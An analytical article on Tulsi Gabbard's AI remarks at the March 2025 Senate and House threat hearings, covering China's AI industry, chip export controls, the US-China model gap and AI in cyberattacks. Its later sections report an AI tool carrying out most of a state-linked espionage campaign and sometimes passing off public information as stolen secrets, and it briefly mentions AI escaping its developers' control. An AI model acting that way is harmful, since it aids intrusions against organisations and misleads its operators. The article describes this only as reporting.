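# Tulsi Gabbard's Remarks on AI at the March 2025 Senate and House Intelligence Hearings

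## The two hearings and whose views Gabbard was stating

The US Senate and House intelligence committees each hold a yearly public hearing on threats to the country. In 2025 the hearings were on 25 and 26 March, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies, was the lead witness at both. She spoke about artificial intelligence three times in public session. Her opening statement at each hearing included one sentence listing AI among the industries in which China aims to compete. At the Senate hearing, she also answered a question from Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, about China's investment in new technology. She said, among other things, that China's generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) was booming. The part of that answer about AI lasted about 26 seconds, according to the time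 stamps in *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*, a commercial transcript of the Senate hearing by Rev.

These remarks give little evidence of Gabbard's own views, and some may not be her opinion, because a Director of National Intelligence at a threats hearing speaks largely on behalf of other people. How far the remarks count as hers depends on the nature of the office and the capacity in which she was speaking at each point.

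### The office, the written assessment and the format

The DNI oversees the coordination of 18 intelligence agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence, citing her husband's health* (2026), and serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser. Congress created the post after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the agencies had not shared what they knew, as Mike Quigley, a Democrat from Illinois, reminded Gabbard at the House hearing (Rev, *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 2*). The DNI does not run the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) or the National Security Agency (NSA), which have their own directors. Gabbard told the Senate that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the DNI's own staff, provides oversight, while the leaders of the separate agencies answer for what happens inside them. Reed's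 *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications* (2026) reports that Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026 and that Bill Pulte had replaced her as acting director by 19 June. Jay Clayton has been DNI since early August 2026, according to Reuters' *Jay Clayton Sworn in as U.S. Director of National Intelligence* (2026).

The committees hold the hearings so that the agencies can present ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, prepares the assessment with all the agencies in response to section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The 2025 edition uses information available up to 18 March, a week before the Senate hearing. Its stated scope is "the most direct, serious threats" to the United States, "primarily during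 the next year". The introduction also allows for cases where attention now might prevent something worse later, but a danger that analysts expected to develop in five or ten years would have a weak case for inclusion.

ODNI organized the 2025 assessment by who poses the threat. It covers drug traffickers, Islamist terrorists and other criminals first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and then cooperation among those four states. No chapter is devoted to a technology, so AI appears as something an adversary has, wants or uses.

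At the hearings, one witness reads an opening statement for the whole panel. In 2025 Gabbard read it, and CIA director John Ratcliffe, FBI director Kash Patel, NSA director Timothy Haugh and Defense Intelligence Agency director Jeffrey Kruse sat alongside her. Members then get five minutes each. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said that the five minutes covered both questions and answers, that there would be only one round, and that everything said in it had to be unclassified. A closed session followed on both days.

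These rules keep public answers short and make it easy for witnesses to defer hard questions. Young, for example, split his five minutes among several witnesses and technologies. When he asked Ratcliffe where the next technological friction with China would come, Ratcliffe named quantum computing and quantum sensing and offered to say more in a classified setting. The agencies could have told senators far more about AI behind closed doors that afternoon than the public heard, or nothing.

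### Collective assessment, answer, opinion

Gabbard's words at the two hearings fall into three groups, and they deserve different weight as evidence of what she thought.

The opening statements carry the most institutional authority and reveal the least about Gabbard's personal views. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (2025), for the Senate committee, and *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to the HPSCI* (2025), for the House committee, she offered "the collective assessment" of the 18 elements of the intelligence community. Sentences from these texts, including the one that names AI, are evidence of what the agencies were prepared to say jointly in public. Gabbard presumably did not object to them, but they reveal nothing more about what she thought.

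The agencies can disagree sharply about a current question even when their director presents a "collective" assessment. At the House hearing, Joaquin Castro, a Democrat from Texas, asked whether the agencies assessed that Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard replied that different agencies had produced "varied assessments", and confirmed that they conflicted. Her spoken statement also differed from the written assessment. ODNI's written figure for deaths from synthetic opioids in the year to October 2024 was more than 52,000, but Gabbard told both committees it was more than 54,000. Small differences in wording between the two are therefore weak evidence of a difference in judgment.

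Gabbard's reply to Young was unscripted. She gave it as DNI, under questioning, and no agency had cleared the exact words. She used the first person plural ("we know", "we expect"), which presents the content as the agencies' knowledge. The selection and emphasis were only partly hers, because Young had already named AI and biotechnology in his question and quoted the written assessment on China's ambition to become a science and technology superpower. He also asked specifically how China's plans threatened ordinary Americans.

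Gabbard distinguished her personal opinions from her official speech. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, asked whether a DNI should be reposting a commentator linked to Russian state media. Gabbard answered that the repost came from a personal account and that she kept her First Amendment right to express personal views. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, later advised against relying on that distinction because the public would hear Gabbard as an official either way.

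Gabbard's exchange with Stacey Plaskett, the delegate from the US Virgin Islands, best tests these distinctions. The administration had cut foreign aid, including programmes that trained journalists in Kenya, and China had reportedly begun training them instead. Plaskett asked whether this would make Kenya more or less receptive to American requests. Gabbard said that strategic competition was clearly taking place, then added, "I'll withhold my personal view to look at an official assessment." Plaskett objected that she had asked for the "director view", not the personal one. Gabbard never gave that view, and Plaskett moved on to Russia.

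Gabbard may have been following a rule of speaking for the agencies only when an assessment exists. If so, her answer on Chinese AI, which she gave without any such reservation, probably passed on analysis she had seen. But an honest guess in reply to Plaskett might have amounted to criticism of the president's aid cuts, and the lack of an assessment was a convenient reason not to make one. Nor did Gabbard always wait for a formal finding before giving her own view as director, which is roughly what Plaskett had wanted. When Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, asked whether Mexico was doing enough against the cartels, she said she could speak only from her own vantage point and then answered that more could "absolutely" be done.

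The Plaskett exchange shows that Gabbard knew the difference between an official and a personal view and could invoke it when she chose. It doesn't prove that a finished assessment supported every confident reply. Gabbard never described any of her remarks on AI as a personal view at either hearing, so presenting her 26 seconds of remarks in the Senate as private opinion would go beyond what she said.

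### What counted as a threat

Gabbard's own influence is easier to see in what the written assessment left out. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, said that all 11 earlier assessments he had seen on the committee named climate change as a significant national security threat, and that this one did not. He asked who had decided that. Gabbard replied that she had directed ODNI staff to focus on the most extreme and critical threats. When King asked whether she had told them to leave out climate change, she said, "I don't recall giving that instruction." She also said that ODNI had sent the finished text to the White House at probably about the same time as to the committee. If that is right, the White House would have had little room to edit it.

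The next day André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked why the assessment left out global health, infectious disease and the causes of migration. Gabbard said she had told the National Intelligence Council "to focus on the most direct and extreme threats that we face", from states and non-state groups. She added that the assessment concentrated on threats the United States could affect.

A subject could fail this rule because its harm might reach Americans only through a long chain of causes, as when drought leads to famine and then migration. The harm might also be too small. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked why Canada did not appear as a source of fentanyl, for example, Gabbard answered that the most extreme fentanyl threat came from and through Mexico. Or there might be no adversary behind the harm. Failing the rule does not mean that a subject is harmless. Gabbard told King that the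 agencies were aware of how the environment might affect operations, and told Carson that intelligence officers needed to keep the conditions he described in mind.

King's suspicion still deserves some weight. He pointed out that the 2019 assessment, under the first Trump administration, had linked climate to migration and political violence, so the agencies had judged the matter serious before. The "most direct and extreme" rule is loose enough that it could be used to justify an omission someone wanted for other reasons, and Gabbard's failure to recall an instruction does not settle whether that happened.

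The rule supports only modest conclusions about AI. The agencies included AI in a list, so one can infer that Gabbard and the National Intelligence Council did not rank it, as a subject in its own right, beside fentanyl or Russian nuclear weapons for the coming year, but not that Gabbard thought AI unimportant or that the agencies saw no long-term danger in it. The rule easily covers China's use of AI, but it has no obvious place for an accident or an AI system that escapes its developers' control, because these need not involve anyone hostile. Silence on such risks in this setting is therefore almost uninformative.

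### The Signal affair and the state of the record

Questions about a Signal group chat left members less time than usual for any of this. On 24 March *The Atlantic* had revealed that senior officials, including Gabbard and Ratcliffe, discussed coming strikes in Yemen in a chat on the messaging app to which someone had mistakenly added the magazine's editor. Going by the time stamps in the two Rev transcripts, the affair took roughly 40 of the Senate's 88 minutes of questions and 43 of the House's 120. That made it by far the largest single topic, though Crawford overstated when he complained that it had "consumed most of" the Senate's time. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, told the witnesses she was giving up her prepared questions on bioterrorism to ask about the chat. Young kept his Signal questions for the closed session, which is why the Senate heard anything from Gabbard about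 Chinese AI.

ODNI published the Senate opening statement as prepared and the House statement as delivered. Rev's transcript of the Senate hearing shows that Gabbard kept close to the script. She dropped a phrase about North Korea's need to defer to Beijing, for example, but delivered the sentence on AI as written. The official text of the House statement contains slips, such as "Khomeini" for Iran's then leader, Khamenei.

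ODNI's two texts end before the questioning. The Rev transcripts include the answers but get some names wrong. The Senate transcript puts Mark Kelly's questions under King's name and gives General Kruse's name as "Krauss". It also attributes to Gabbard a reply that strike deliberations belong in classified channels, although Kelly had just asked Ratcliffe the question. In the House transcript, Ben Cline of Virginia appears as "Klein", and the page's heading labels the session a Senate hearing. Any written answers from Gabbard would also count as testimony. Crawford said that members would submit questions they had no time to ask, and Tom Cotton, the Senate chairman, expected written questions from Susan Collins and James Risch.

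The mislabelling does not affect the answer on AI, because Cotton calls on Young by name, Young addresses "Director Gabbard", and after she answers, Young asks Ratcliffe a follow-up question.

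## China as a competitor in AI: the opening statements

Gabbard turned to AI about nine minutes into her Senate statement, after discussing cartels, Islamist terrorists, criminal hackers and China's armed forces. She said that China wanted to compete in "other critical global industries" as well, and named AI first, followed by the making of legacy chips, biotechnology (biomanufacturing and gene sequencing) and the manufacture of medicines and medical supplies. She used the same words in the House the next day. Legacy chips are semiconductors made with older processes for use in cars, appliances and weapons, as distinct from the advanced chips that train AI. The Rev and CNN (2025) transcripts mistakenly put a comma after "legacy", which turns it into a separate industry. ODNI's own text has no comma there.

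Gabbard had just described China's hold on the mining and processing of critical minerals, so the word "other" puts AI in the same category, as a product with suppliers and customers. If AI is such an industry, the danger is that American companies lose the market, Americans come to depend on a rival for something they need, and the rival then threatens to withhold it.

Gabbard's opening statements of March 2025 dealt with AI only as an industry. They did not address people using AI as a weapon, for example to fake a video, break into a network or choose a target, where market share hardly matters. They also did not address hazards from AI itself, such as a system escaping its developers' control.

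### Does the argument fit AI?

Gabbard didn't set out a formal argument, but the sentences around the one on AI supply the premises of one:

1. China is the "most capable strategic competitor" of the United States.
2. AI is a critical global industry in which China aims to compete.
3. China competes through larger scale, lower costs, state subsidies that are often heavy, and weaker regulatory standards than Western countries require.
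4. This strategy has given China a lead in "many parts" of the listed sectors and of the supply chains behind them.

These premises imply that China's AI industry is a threat worth raising at the hearing. Senators heard all four, but House members heard only the first two, because Gabbard went straight from the list of industries to Russia. She shortened the House statement elsewhere too, dropping a sentence on North Korea's readiness for another nuclear test and one on China's military expansion in the Asia-Pacific, and she added a closing defence of the Signal chat. She therefore most likely made the cut to save time, not because she had second thoughts about China. The House was left with only the claims that China is strong and wants to compete in AI, which nobody disputes.

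Premises 3 and 4 generalize about several sectors, so they can hold for the group and still fail for AI. They hold best for physical goods. In the written assessment, ODNI put China's share of world capacity for legacy logic chips at 39.3 percent and expected China to add more capacity through 2028 than all other countries combined. American imports of Chinese pharmaceuticals rose from $2.1 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. ODNI blamed subsidies for a surge of cheap exports, using steel as its example, and the lower standards it described were quality, safety and environmental standards in medicine. The only statistic Gabbard gave the Senate after claiming a Chinese lead was that China had five first-in-class drug approvals at home and three from the US Food and Drug Administration in 2023.

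The point about state funding applies to AI. ODNI wrote that the Chinese government was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in priority technologies, including AI. The points about scale and low cost apply less well. A subsidized steelmaker can undercut foreign mills on every ton, but an AI model costs almost nothing to copy, and a shortage of advanced chips limits developers more often than the cost of producing another unit does.

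The claim about regulation fits the facts least well. By March 2025 China had some of the most detailed rules on generative AI anywhere, and a company offering a chatbot to the public faced stricter rules there than in the United States. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, hold companies responsible for what their public services generate and require them to obtain training data lawfully. A service that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment, register its algorithm with the authorities, and uphold "core socialist values" in its output. The United States had no federal counterpart, and in January 2025 President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety.

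Gabbard's version is partly defensible. The Chinese measures do not cover systems that a company builds without offering them to the public, and they mainly control speech, so a developer could obey them and still take less care over privacy or safety than European law demands. "Weaker than in the West" might then be true of Europe but not of the United States. However, Gabbard never made this argument, and ODNI's assessment contains nothing to support the claim for AI.

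Whether China led in "many parts" of AI depends on which parts are meant. ODNI judged that Chinese companies were already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance, but it did not claim that China led overall. How far Chinese language models trailed American ones is a separate question, which is relevant to Gabbard's answer to Young.

ODNI's written account of how China catches up in technology also differs considerably from Gabbard's. ODNI listed investment, the purchase and theft of intellectual property, cyber operations, talent recruitment, international collaboration and sanctions evasion. According to ODNI, Chinese entities had figured in as many as 80 percent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. These methods explain progress in AI much better than cheap production under lax rules does, and Gabbard's argument would have been stronger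 if she had cited them.

### Chips and minerals

A rival can stop selling gallium, but it is harder to see what China could have withheld from Americans in AI in 2025, when they had their own AI models. The main thing one country could deny another was advanced chips, and the United States was denying them to China. Gabbard described this dispute just before her sentence on AI, without mentioning that AI was at stake.

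The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began restricting China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them in October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and updated them again in April 2024. The step relevant to Gabbard's account came on 2 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, when *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS also added 140 organizations to its list of restricted foreign parties. It said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

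The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and imposed stricter checks on graphite. It also banned the sale of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. MOFCOM (2024) cited national security and non-proliferation as its reasons. Gabbard called the ban a "direct response" to the American chip controls, and she was almost certainly right, since the two announcements came a day apart.

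Gabbard accurately said the controls were meant to limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but she left out what the chips were for. A listener new to the subject would have seen no connection between her remarks about metals and the list that followed, which included AI, although slowing Chinese AI was the first objective BIS had named for the controls. She also didn't say whether the controls were working. ODNI went a little further in writing, reporting that China had made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment but would struggle to produce them in volume and at high quality without the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

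Both governments have since relaxed these measures without abandoning them. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The exporter must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

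The trade has been brief so far. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. A day earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department had restricted sales to third-party data centres abroad, through which Chinese companies might get around the controls, and required new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

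China suspended the minerals ban for a year in November 2025. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension, but only from 28 November to 27 January 2027. The clause against American military users never lapsed, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Gabbard had said the metals mattered for chips and defence technologies, so her concern about defence still stands.

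### The 2030 goal and other passages Gabbard left out

In March 2025, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030". Gabbard did not say this sentence at either public hearing. On the intelligence agencies' published probability scale, "almost certainly" means a 95 to 99 percent chance. That figure applies only to whether the strategy existed, and ODNI gave no odds that it would succeed. The wording also implies that the United States was still ahead.

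The 2030 date appears to come from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council published in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. ODNI did not cite the plan, but the year and the ambition match. The plan's target is world leadership, and "displacing the United States" is the agencies' description of what reaching it would mean. The goal had been public for more than seven years, so it was not a new intelligence finding.

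The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported China's 2030 AI aim in its second paragraph, just after Taiwan. The Edge Malaysia's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* (2025) did the same, but it was a longer version of the same news story, so it hardly counts as a second editor's judgment. Both attributed the aim to the agencies' report and quoted Gabbard only on China's weapons and its standing as a competitor. The Edge Malaysia also carried replies from China's foreign ministry, which complained of "outdated Cold War thinking", and from the Chinese embassy in Washington. Neither reply, as quoted, mentioned AI.

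Gabbard left out most of the rest of what ODNI had written on the subject, including nearly everything about AI as a weapon. ODNI thought the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks. It listed intelligent weapons and mass surveillance among China's uses for AI. It also reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up arguments among Americans over drugs, immigration and abortion. It expected Beijing to use AI to make such campaigns harder to detect.

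Gabbard's opening statements did not connect Russia with AI. Her passage on Russia covered nuclear weapons, hacking and anti-satellite weapons. In its written account, ODNI said Russia was already using deepfakes to spread misinformation and AI-enabled equipment to counter drones in Ukraine. It expected the military uses to improve Russian tactics in any later conflict with the United States or NATO. It also described Russian efforts to work with China and other partners on developing and governing AI. Russia's weakness was hardware, where its few chipmakers had mastered nothing finer than 65 nanometres. They hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a size that counts as legacy production in China.

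Anyone who heard only the opening statements would have concluded that American intelligence saw AI as a Chinese business interest. The omissions are weak evidence about Gabbard, because a Chinese target for 2030 was easy to leave out under her "most direct and extreme" rule.

### March 2026

A year later, Gabbard (2026) gave AI its own passage in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*. She told the Senate committee on 18 March that AI was a "defining technology" and that China was the most capable competitor in it. She said AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, citing an August 2025 extortion operation in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. She also said that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts and could help design weapons.

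The next day, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told the House committee that China aimed to displace the United States as "the global AI leader by 2030". She had not said that sentence to the Senate.

Gabbard also came close to describing AI as a hazard in itself. At both hearings she said it would be critical to keep humans in control of how people use AI, and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She could have meant an enemy's autonomous weapons, since her next remarks were about the battlefield. But a call for human control over AI in general goes further than a warning about China, and she had said nothing like it in the opening statements of 2025. It is also advice, which is unusual in a threat assessment. She had begun both statements by saying that they did not convey her personal views,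 so the advice may not be her own. ODNI's written assessment for 2026 also warned about autonomy in warfare, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

Defense One found that ODNI gave AI far more prominence in its 2026 report than in the previous two, but that election interference and disinformation had almost disappeared from both the report and the Senate hearing. It also described the August 2025 extortion as China-run, while Gabbard's published text attributes it only to "cyber actors".

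Neither opening statement repeated the argument about subsidies, scale and weak regulation. In the passage of the 2026 assessment that Defense One quotes, ODNI attributed China's spread of AI at home and abroad to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Of these, Gabbard had cited only government funding in her explanation to the Senate a year before.

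## The answer to Senator Young: China's generative AI and attacks on infrastructure

Young questioned Gabbard about an hour and a half into the Senate hearing. He said China was making "generational investments" in AI, biotechnology and other fields to protect itself from supply disruptions and to lead the world in some areas. He quoted ODNI on China's ambition to be a technology superpower, then asked Gabbard how China was pursuing it in ways that "directly target the security and prosperity of everyday Americans".

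Gabbard answered for a little over a minute. She spent the first 41 seconds, according to the time stamps in Rev's transcript, on critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water and telecommunications. She said China was trying to use "these capabilities" to keep exploiting weaknesses there, and she was especially concerned about "asymmetric attacks that have been placed within our critical infrastructure", which China could exploit in a conflict. She then said China was "experiencing a boom in their generative AI capability" and "competing very heavily against our own AI capabilities". She said AI "can and will be used" in every sector of American society, and she expected China to keep doing the same at home.

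Gabbard made four claims in that minute: China has hidden access to American infrastructure, its generative AI is booming, it competes hard with the United States in AI, and AI is a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every industry will use the way it uses electricity.

Only the claim about infrastructure answers Young's question. Gabbard did not say how a boom in Chinese AI might harm Americans' jobs or safety. Her remark about every sector is nearly a truism and applies equally to China and the United States. It was also her only comment on AI in American life at either hearing, and she expressed neither hope nor alarm.

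### Did Gabbard say China used AI to break in?

Gabbard did not say that AI had played a part in any intrusion, though a listener could easily have thought she did. Her phrase "these capabilities" can only refer back to Young's list of technologies, which included AI. But the list also included biotechnology, which nobody thinks China is using to break into power companies, so she was most likely using the phrase loosely to introduce a subject she wanted to raise. She did not mention AI when she described the access China already had, or hacking when she came to AI. At most, she said that China was trying to use new technology against infrastructure.

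ODNI didn't say so either. Its written passage on Chinese cyber operations contains nothing about AI. It concerns two campaigns, which go by names that Microsoft uses for hackers it links to China:

- **Volt Typhoon** is a campaign of pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime so as to disrupt it in a conflict. ODNI thought that if Beijing believed a major war with the United States was imminent, it might attack infrastructure to slow American decisions, spread panic and hinder the movement of troops.
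- **Salt Typhoon** is a compromise of American telecommunications companies. Access of this kind is valuable mainly for spying, since it can expose calls, messages and records of who contacted whom.

Gabbard did not name either campaign in her answer to Young, but her description of attacks "placed" in infrastructure sounds like Volt Typhoon. In her opening statement to the House the next day, she spoke of China "pre-positioning additional asymmetric attack options", according to Rev's second transcript. So by "attacks" she probably meant access that China could use to attack, rather than damage it had already done.

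General Haugh, the NSA director, told Senator Ted Budd that the agencies learned of Volt Typhoon after companies noticed odd activity on their networks and asked for help understanding it, according to CNN's *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Hearing To Examine Worldwide Threats* (2025). American agencies had reported in February 2024 that the hackers had kept their access to some victims' networks for at least five years, so they must have got in well before generative AI was of much use to a hacker. China therefore did not need generative AI to create the danger Gabbard described, though AI may have added to it since.

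Young then summed up her answer and added a point about misinformation. He listed two vulnerabilities, cyberattacks and China's "leveraging of AI towards misinformation", which he said was moving "increasingly into the physical realm". It isn't clear what he meant by the physical realm. Gabbard had not mentioned misinformation, so the warning about China's use of AI for it was Young's. She had no chance to agree or object, because he immediately asked Ratcliffe a question.

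Young may have been thinking of a sentence ODNI wrote about the Chinese military's plans for large language models, which included creating fake news. ODNI called those plans probable, which on the intelligence agencies' scale means a 55 to 80 percent chance, and did not report that the military had carried any of them out. The phrase "enable attack networks" is the closest ODNI came to connecting Chinese AI with hacking. It most naturally means helping attacks on computer networks, though it could also mean running networks of fake accounts.

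### The boom and the competition

Gabbard took the word "boom" from the same paragraph of the written assessment, where ODNI described "a boom in generative AI with the rapid emergence of a large number" of Chinese models. Her claim of a boom in "capability" is stronger than ODNI's claim about quantity, because a country could release a hundred mediocre models in a year without getting any closer to the frontier.

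The stronger claim was fair in March 2025. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best generally available reasoning model, on mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. DeepSeek let anyone download R1. Hardly anyone had heard of the company before, and the shock wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. R1 showed that a Chinese developer could follow the American leaders within months despite US export controls on the best chips. It didn't show that China was ahead, but Gabbard hadn't claimed that.

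The boom also continued after DeepSeek's period of prominence. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones, and that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing the country's most advanced models. Gul now counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three leading American ones.

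How close the competition has become depends greatly on how it is measured. One measure is how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. CAISI used this measure in April 2026 and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In mid-2026, the German broadcaster DW described a lag of just a few months, down from as much as five years. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one.

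Others measure the gap by comparing test scores, which made it look small for most of 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

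Percentages like these can mislead once a test becomes easy. Suppose an American model scores 96 out of 100 and a Chinese one 93. The gap is about 3 percent, but the Chinese model makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index of model ability, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now ranks twelfth. It scores 47, which is 28 percent below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, so much of its fall came from the change of test. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work. Qi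 also suspects that the American lead is growing because AI is starting to help improve its successors.

The estimates in months are probably the better guide, because they do not shrink just because a test has become too easy. However, CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its figure leaves out any models that developers on either side had not released. By any of these measures, Gabbard's phrase "competing very heavily" was accurate in 2025 and is accurate now. It was also cautious, since a country can compete heavily while eight months behind. Gabbard gave senators no estimate of the gap, although the agencies' sentence about China's 2030 goal implied that the United States was ahead.

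### AI in state-linked intrusions since 2025

Gabbard did not connect generative AI to Chinese cyberattacks in March 2025, but a case linking the two emerged within months. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state used one of Anthropic's AI tools to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few decisions. The AI sometimes presented public information as a stolen secret.

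China's hackers used an American tool, so they did not have to wait for China's own AI industry to catch up. The danger in this case depended on who could get access to a capable model, wherever it came from. The size of the Chinese boom is therefore a poor measure of the danger to American networks. Gabbard's answer put the two subjects side by side, which could suggest that one drives the other.

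Attackers outside China have also used this method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that it had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One was a Russian espionage group that targeted Ukrainian and European governments and makers of military drones.

Reports of Chinese use have become frequent. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firms CrowdStrike and Kaspersky described attacks in which China-linked hackers used two AI platforms, Artex and CyberStrikeAI. Google found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 4 December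 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

These cases mostly concern spying and theft. None shows AI being used to plant the kind of access to a power grid or water system that made Volt Typhoon alarming. The same skills would presumably help with that, since a hacker must first get into the network. But calling Gabbard's answer a forecast would be too generous. She made no prediction about AI and hacking in 2025, and first made one publicly in her March 2026 statements, after Anthropic's disclosure. ODNI has a slightly better claim to foresight because of its phrase "enable attack networks".

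### Deterring China: the answer to Cline

At the House hearing, Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, directly raised the Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon intrusions. He said that China was acting "with impunity" because the previous administration had lacked an effective way to deter it, and asked whether the United States could do more through legal action, export controls, trade and other means.

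"In short, the answer is yes," Gabbard said. She added that much depended on planning across government and working closely with private companies to harden the country's infrastructure. The country also had to look at its capabilities, "both defensive and offensive", and decide how to use them, she said.

A government can deter an attacker by making the attack likely to fail or by making the attacker expect to suffer for it. Gabbard mentioned both without giving detail, and took up none of the options Cline had offered. Preventing successful attacks is the more difficult of the two for a government, because private companies control 99 percent of American critical infrastructure, by Haugh's figure, and the administration was then cutting staff at CISA, the federal agency that helps them defend it. Haugh had said a little more about retaliation in the Senate, where he told Budd that the defense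 secretary had given him clear guidance on an "aggressive approach" to restoring deterrence. He kept the rest for the closed session.

Gabbard's reply to Cline on cyber operations lasted 28 seconds. She used the next minute and a half to defend herself and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the Signal chat. She did not mention AI, though a question about Chinese hacking and export controls was a natural occasion to do so.

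### Quantum technology and cryptocurrency

When Young asked about the next source of technological friction with China, Ratcliffe discussed quantum computing, which might one day break widely used encryption, and quantum sensing, which allows extremely precise measurement. He did not mention AI. That doesn't necessarily mean he thought it less important, because the question was about what would come next and the contest over AI had already begun.

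When Young asked about biotechnology, Haugh said the agencies were "following DNI's guidance" in putting more resources into understanding where China invests and how that affects the American economy. If so, Gabbard had made Chinese technology investment a priority within weeks of taking office. But Haugh was talking about biotechnology, so his answer is at most weak evidence that the guidance was about AI.

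With little time left, Young asked Gabbard how well the United States could disrupt foreign thefts of cryptocurrency, such as North Korea's. A month earlier, the FBI had blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Gabbard said the stolen money had had "a significant effect on North Korea's capabilities", then deferred to "our technical experts" on what the agencies were doing about it. A colleague suggested leaving the matter for the closed session. Rev attributes that remark to Ratcliffe, and CNN attributes it to General Haugh. CNN is probably right, because Patel spoke next and said he agreed with "the general".

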